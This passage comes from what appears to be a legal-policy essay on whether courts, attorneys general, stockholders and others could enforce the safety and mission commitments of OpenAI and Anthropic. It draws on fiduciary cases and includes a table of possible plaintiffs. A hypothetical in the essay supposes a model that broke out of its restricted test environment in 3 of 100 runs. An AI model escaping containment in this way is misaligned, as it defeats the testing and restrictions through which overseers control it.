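The commitment's legal force is doubtful too. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" it obtained. One of Delaware's conditions is that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission (Delaware News, 2025). California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes its principles as those the company will use. But according to Not For Private Gain, the promise to stop and assist would bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate, where it does not appear. Both attorneys general also identified the Charter by its web page, and OpenAI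 can edit that page without giving 21 days' notice.

OpenAI makes more definite promises in its safety policies, which it can rewrite. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as cyber operations. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for such models before any reached that level. It designated its model Astra critical in cyber operations without having added them, according to Not For Private Gain, although it had paused some work and promised an update.

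In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, and the state can penalise the company for violating it. The framework omits the commitment to stop development and reduces the commitment to work with outside testers to a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A lab has an obvious reason to keep its firmest promises out of documents that a state can enforce.

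Other promises are almost entirely open-ended. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. A judge would have no way to tell which product gave up too much control. In the same essay, OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anyone could check whether OpenAI kept that promise, though few people could sue over a breach.

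OpenAI has also adopted five principles, beginning with democratization (OpenAI, 2026). Directors can cite democratization to support an early release, or the Charter's principle of long-term safety to support a delay.

Anthropic's promises vary in the same way. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which an accountant could verify. The article also reports that experts say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and includes a warning that Anthropic could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose.

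### Why directors need discretion

A good defence of the vague mission is that OpenAI's founders did not know enough in 2015 to write a precise one. Frazier reported that Altman admitted in 2025 that they "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish it. A certificate that fixed the lab's methods would soon have been out of date. By OpenAI's account, GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier.

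A precise promise can also become dangerous, as a strict duty to open-source every model would have. Directors have to choose among options that all plausibly benefit humanity, such as a free chatbot, a slower release or medical research. Most judges know less about AI than the directors do, and a judge who made these choices for them would in effect be running the lab.

A judge can examine how directors reached a decision, and whose interests they had in mind, without deciding what is best for humanity. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), patients sued the trustees of Sibley Hospital in Washington. The trustees had left large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, some at banks with which trustees had ties. The hospital's finance and investment committees had not met for about a decade. The judge found that trustees had breached their duties, without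 having to decide what good medicine is. He let them stay on as trustees but ordered them to adopt an investment policy and disclose their ties to banks.

His order is typical of what this kind of review can achieve. A court can make directors meet, read reports and declare their interests, but it will usually not overturn an honest and informed decision that turns out badly for humanity.

### How a court would review each board

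The OpenAI Foundation's directors are bound by charity law. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's Supreme Court gave charity directors much the same deference as it gives company directors, so a judge will not normally second-guess an honest and informed choice. But the court also held that charity directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals, and that they breach it if they put those goals in obvious and immediate danger. A Foundation director who let a dangerous release go ahead for the sake of investors' returns would be disloyal, even if she were fully informed.

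Section 365 only requires Anthropic's directors to balance interests, and the same is true of OpenAI Group's directors on commercial questions. A plaintiff has to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or plainly unreasonable, and can't win just by proving that they considered investors' money.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission in OpenAI Group's safety and security decisions should be easier to enforce than the mission itself, because a judge mainly has to find out what the directors considered. Similarly, a judge can decide whether an employer rejected a woman because she was pregnant without working out who would have been the best employee. But no court has applied the rule yet, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets "safety and security".

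The rule's main weakness is that directors can still justify considering money as a means to the mission. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, and staying there is expensive. A director could argue that she wanted revenue for research, not for stockholders. If judges always accepted this argument, the rule would add very little to ordinary balancing.

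### A hypothetical release

Suppose a lab expects a new model to bring in $1 billion before the quarter ends, enough for the lab to meet its revenue target. In tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment in 3 of 100 runs. The safety staff object in writing and ask for six more weeks. The directors read the objection, discuss it for an hour and vote to release the model. The only reason given in the minutes is that the lab cannot afford to miss its target.

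The financial pressure is realistic. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026 was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Labs do sometimes accept commercial setbacks, and OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

If the lab were Anthropic, a suit would probably fail, because the directors knew about the danger and may weigh revenue against it. The plaintiffs could argue that no sensible person would release a model that escapes 3% of the time, but the directors would find experts who thought the risk manageable. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". The law largely lets the directors decide what to do at that point.

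Anthropic's trustees could respond without going to court, though perhaps not decisively. They can appoint or remove the director in their fourth seat only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of another outlet's report.

If the lab were OpenAI, the plaintiff would have a much stronger case. Releasing a model despite a safety objection is plainly a safety decision, and the minutes record a financial reason for it. The directors would answer that the $1 billion was for the mission. A judge could check whether they had discussed what the money would pay for, or discussed whether humanity would be better off with the model six weeks earlier. If that explanation first appeared in the company's legal papers, she would have good reason to disbelieve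 it.

Now suppose the directors had recorded in the minutes that a less careful competitor would gain customers and influence during the delay. That would be a mission-based reason given at the time, and the suit would probably fail even if they were wrong. Well-advised directors will learn to write minutes like these, so suits under this rule will probably succeed more often against careless boards than against cynical ones.

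The result could change at both labs if managers had kept the objection from the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A lab's stockholder could make the same argument about a board that had no way to hear safety objections. She would not have to prove anything about the mission, and the ownership threshold for balancing suits should not apply. Delaware courts enforce the board's duty to monitor most readily when the board has ignored a legal risk, and SB 53 creates such a risk by requiring large developers to follow their published safety plans.

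The table applies the original hypothetical, in which the board saw the objection, to each possible representative.

| Representative | Lab | What they would learn | Whether they could sue | Standard | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | OpenAI | What OpenAI discloses in meetings or under subpoena | Yes, the Foundation and its directors | Charity law | Use of the Foundation's power to halt the model; removal of directors |
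| State attorney general | Anthropic | What a subpoena produces | Only under general law | Deception, or danger to the public | Safer conduct; penalties |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Its safety committee could see the tests and the objection | Yes, the company's directors; one Foundation director could probably sue her colleagues | Mission-only rule; charity law | Withdrawal of the model; a new decision |
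| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | What the company and its directors tell the trustees | Probably not over the balance, with a single share | None, since trustees can replace directors without a court | Nothing |
| Stockholders | OpenAI | Minutes, if a judge lets them inspect | Yes, with 2% of the stock; perhaps with less under the mission-only rule | Mission-only rule | Withdrawal of the model; a new decision |
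| Stockholders | Anthropic | Minutes, if a judge lets them inspect | Yes, with $2 million of stock | Balancing | A declaration of breach; a new decision |
| Donors | OpenAI | News reports | Possibly, if their gifts carried conditions | Terms of the gift | Protection of charitable assets; probably not withdrawal |
| Donors | Anthropic | News reports | No, because it is not a charity | None | Nothing |
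| Employees | Both | The objection, and perhaps the board's reasons | Over retaliation, or as stockholders | Whistleblower law | Reinstatement; money |
| Advocacy groups | Both | Leaks and published reports | Not over the mission | None for the mission | Nothing for the mission |
| Legislators | Both | Testimony and documents they demand | No | None | Nothing, though they can change the law |
| Members of the public | Both | News reports | Only if the model harms them | Injury law | Compensation |

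The employees would know about the objection before the release but could not sue over the mission. Most people who could sue would learn of it afterwards and would depend on the directors' records. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require the Safety and Security Committee to document important decisions as it makes them, with evidence that it considered only the mission. California's attorney general could ask for this at his next quarterly meeting with OpenAI. The committee could still falsify its record, but several people would have to agree to do so, and any of them might later testify about it.
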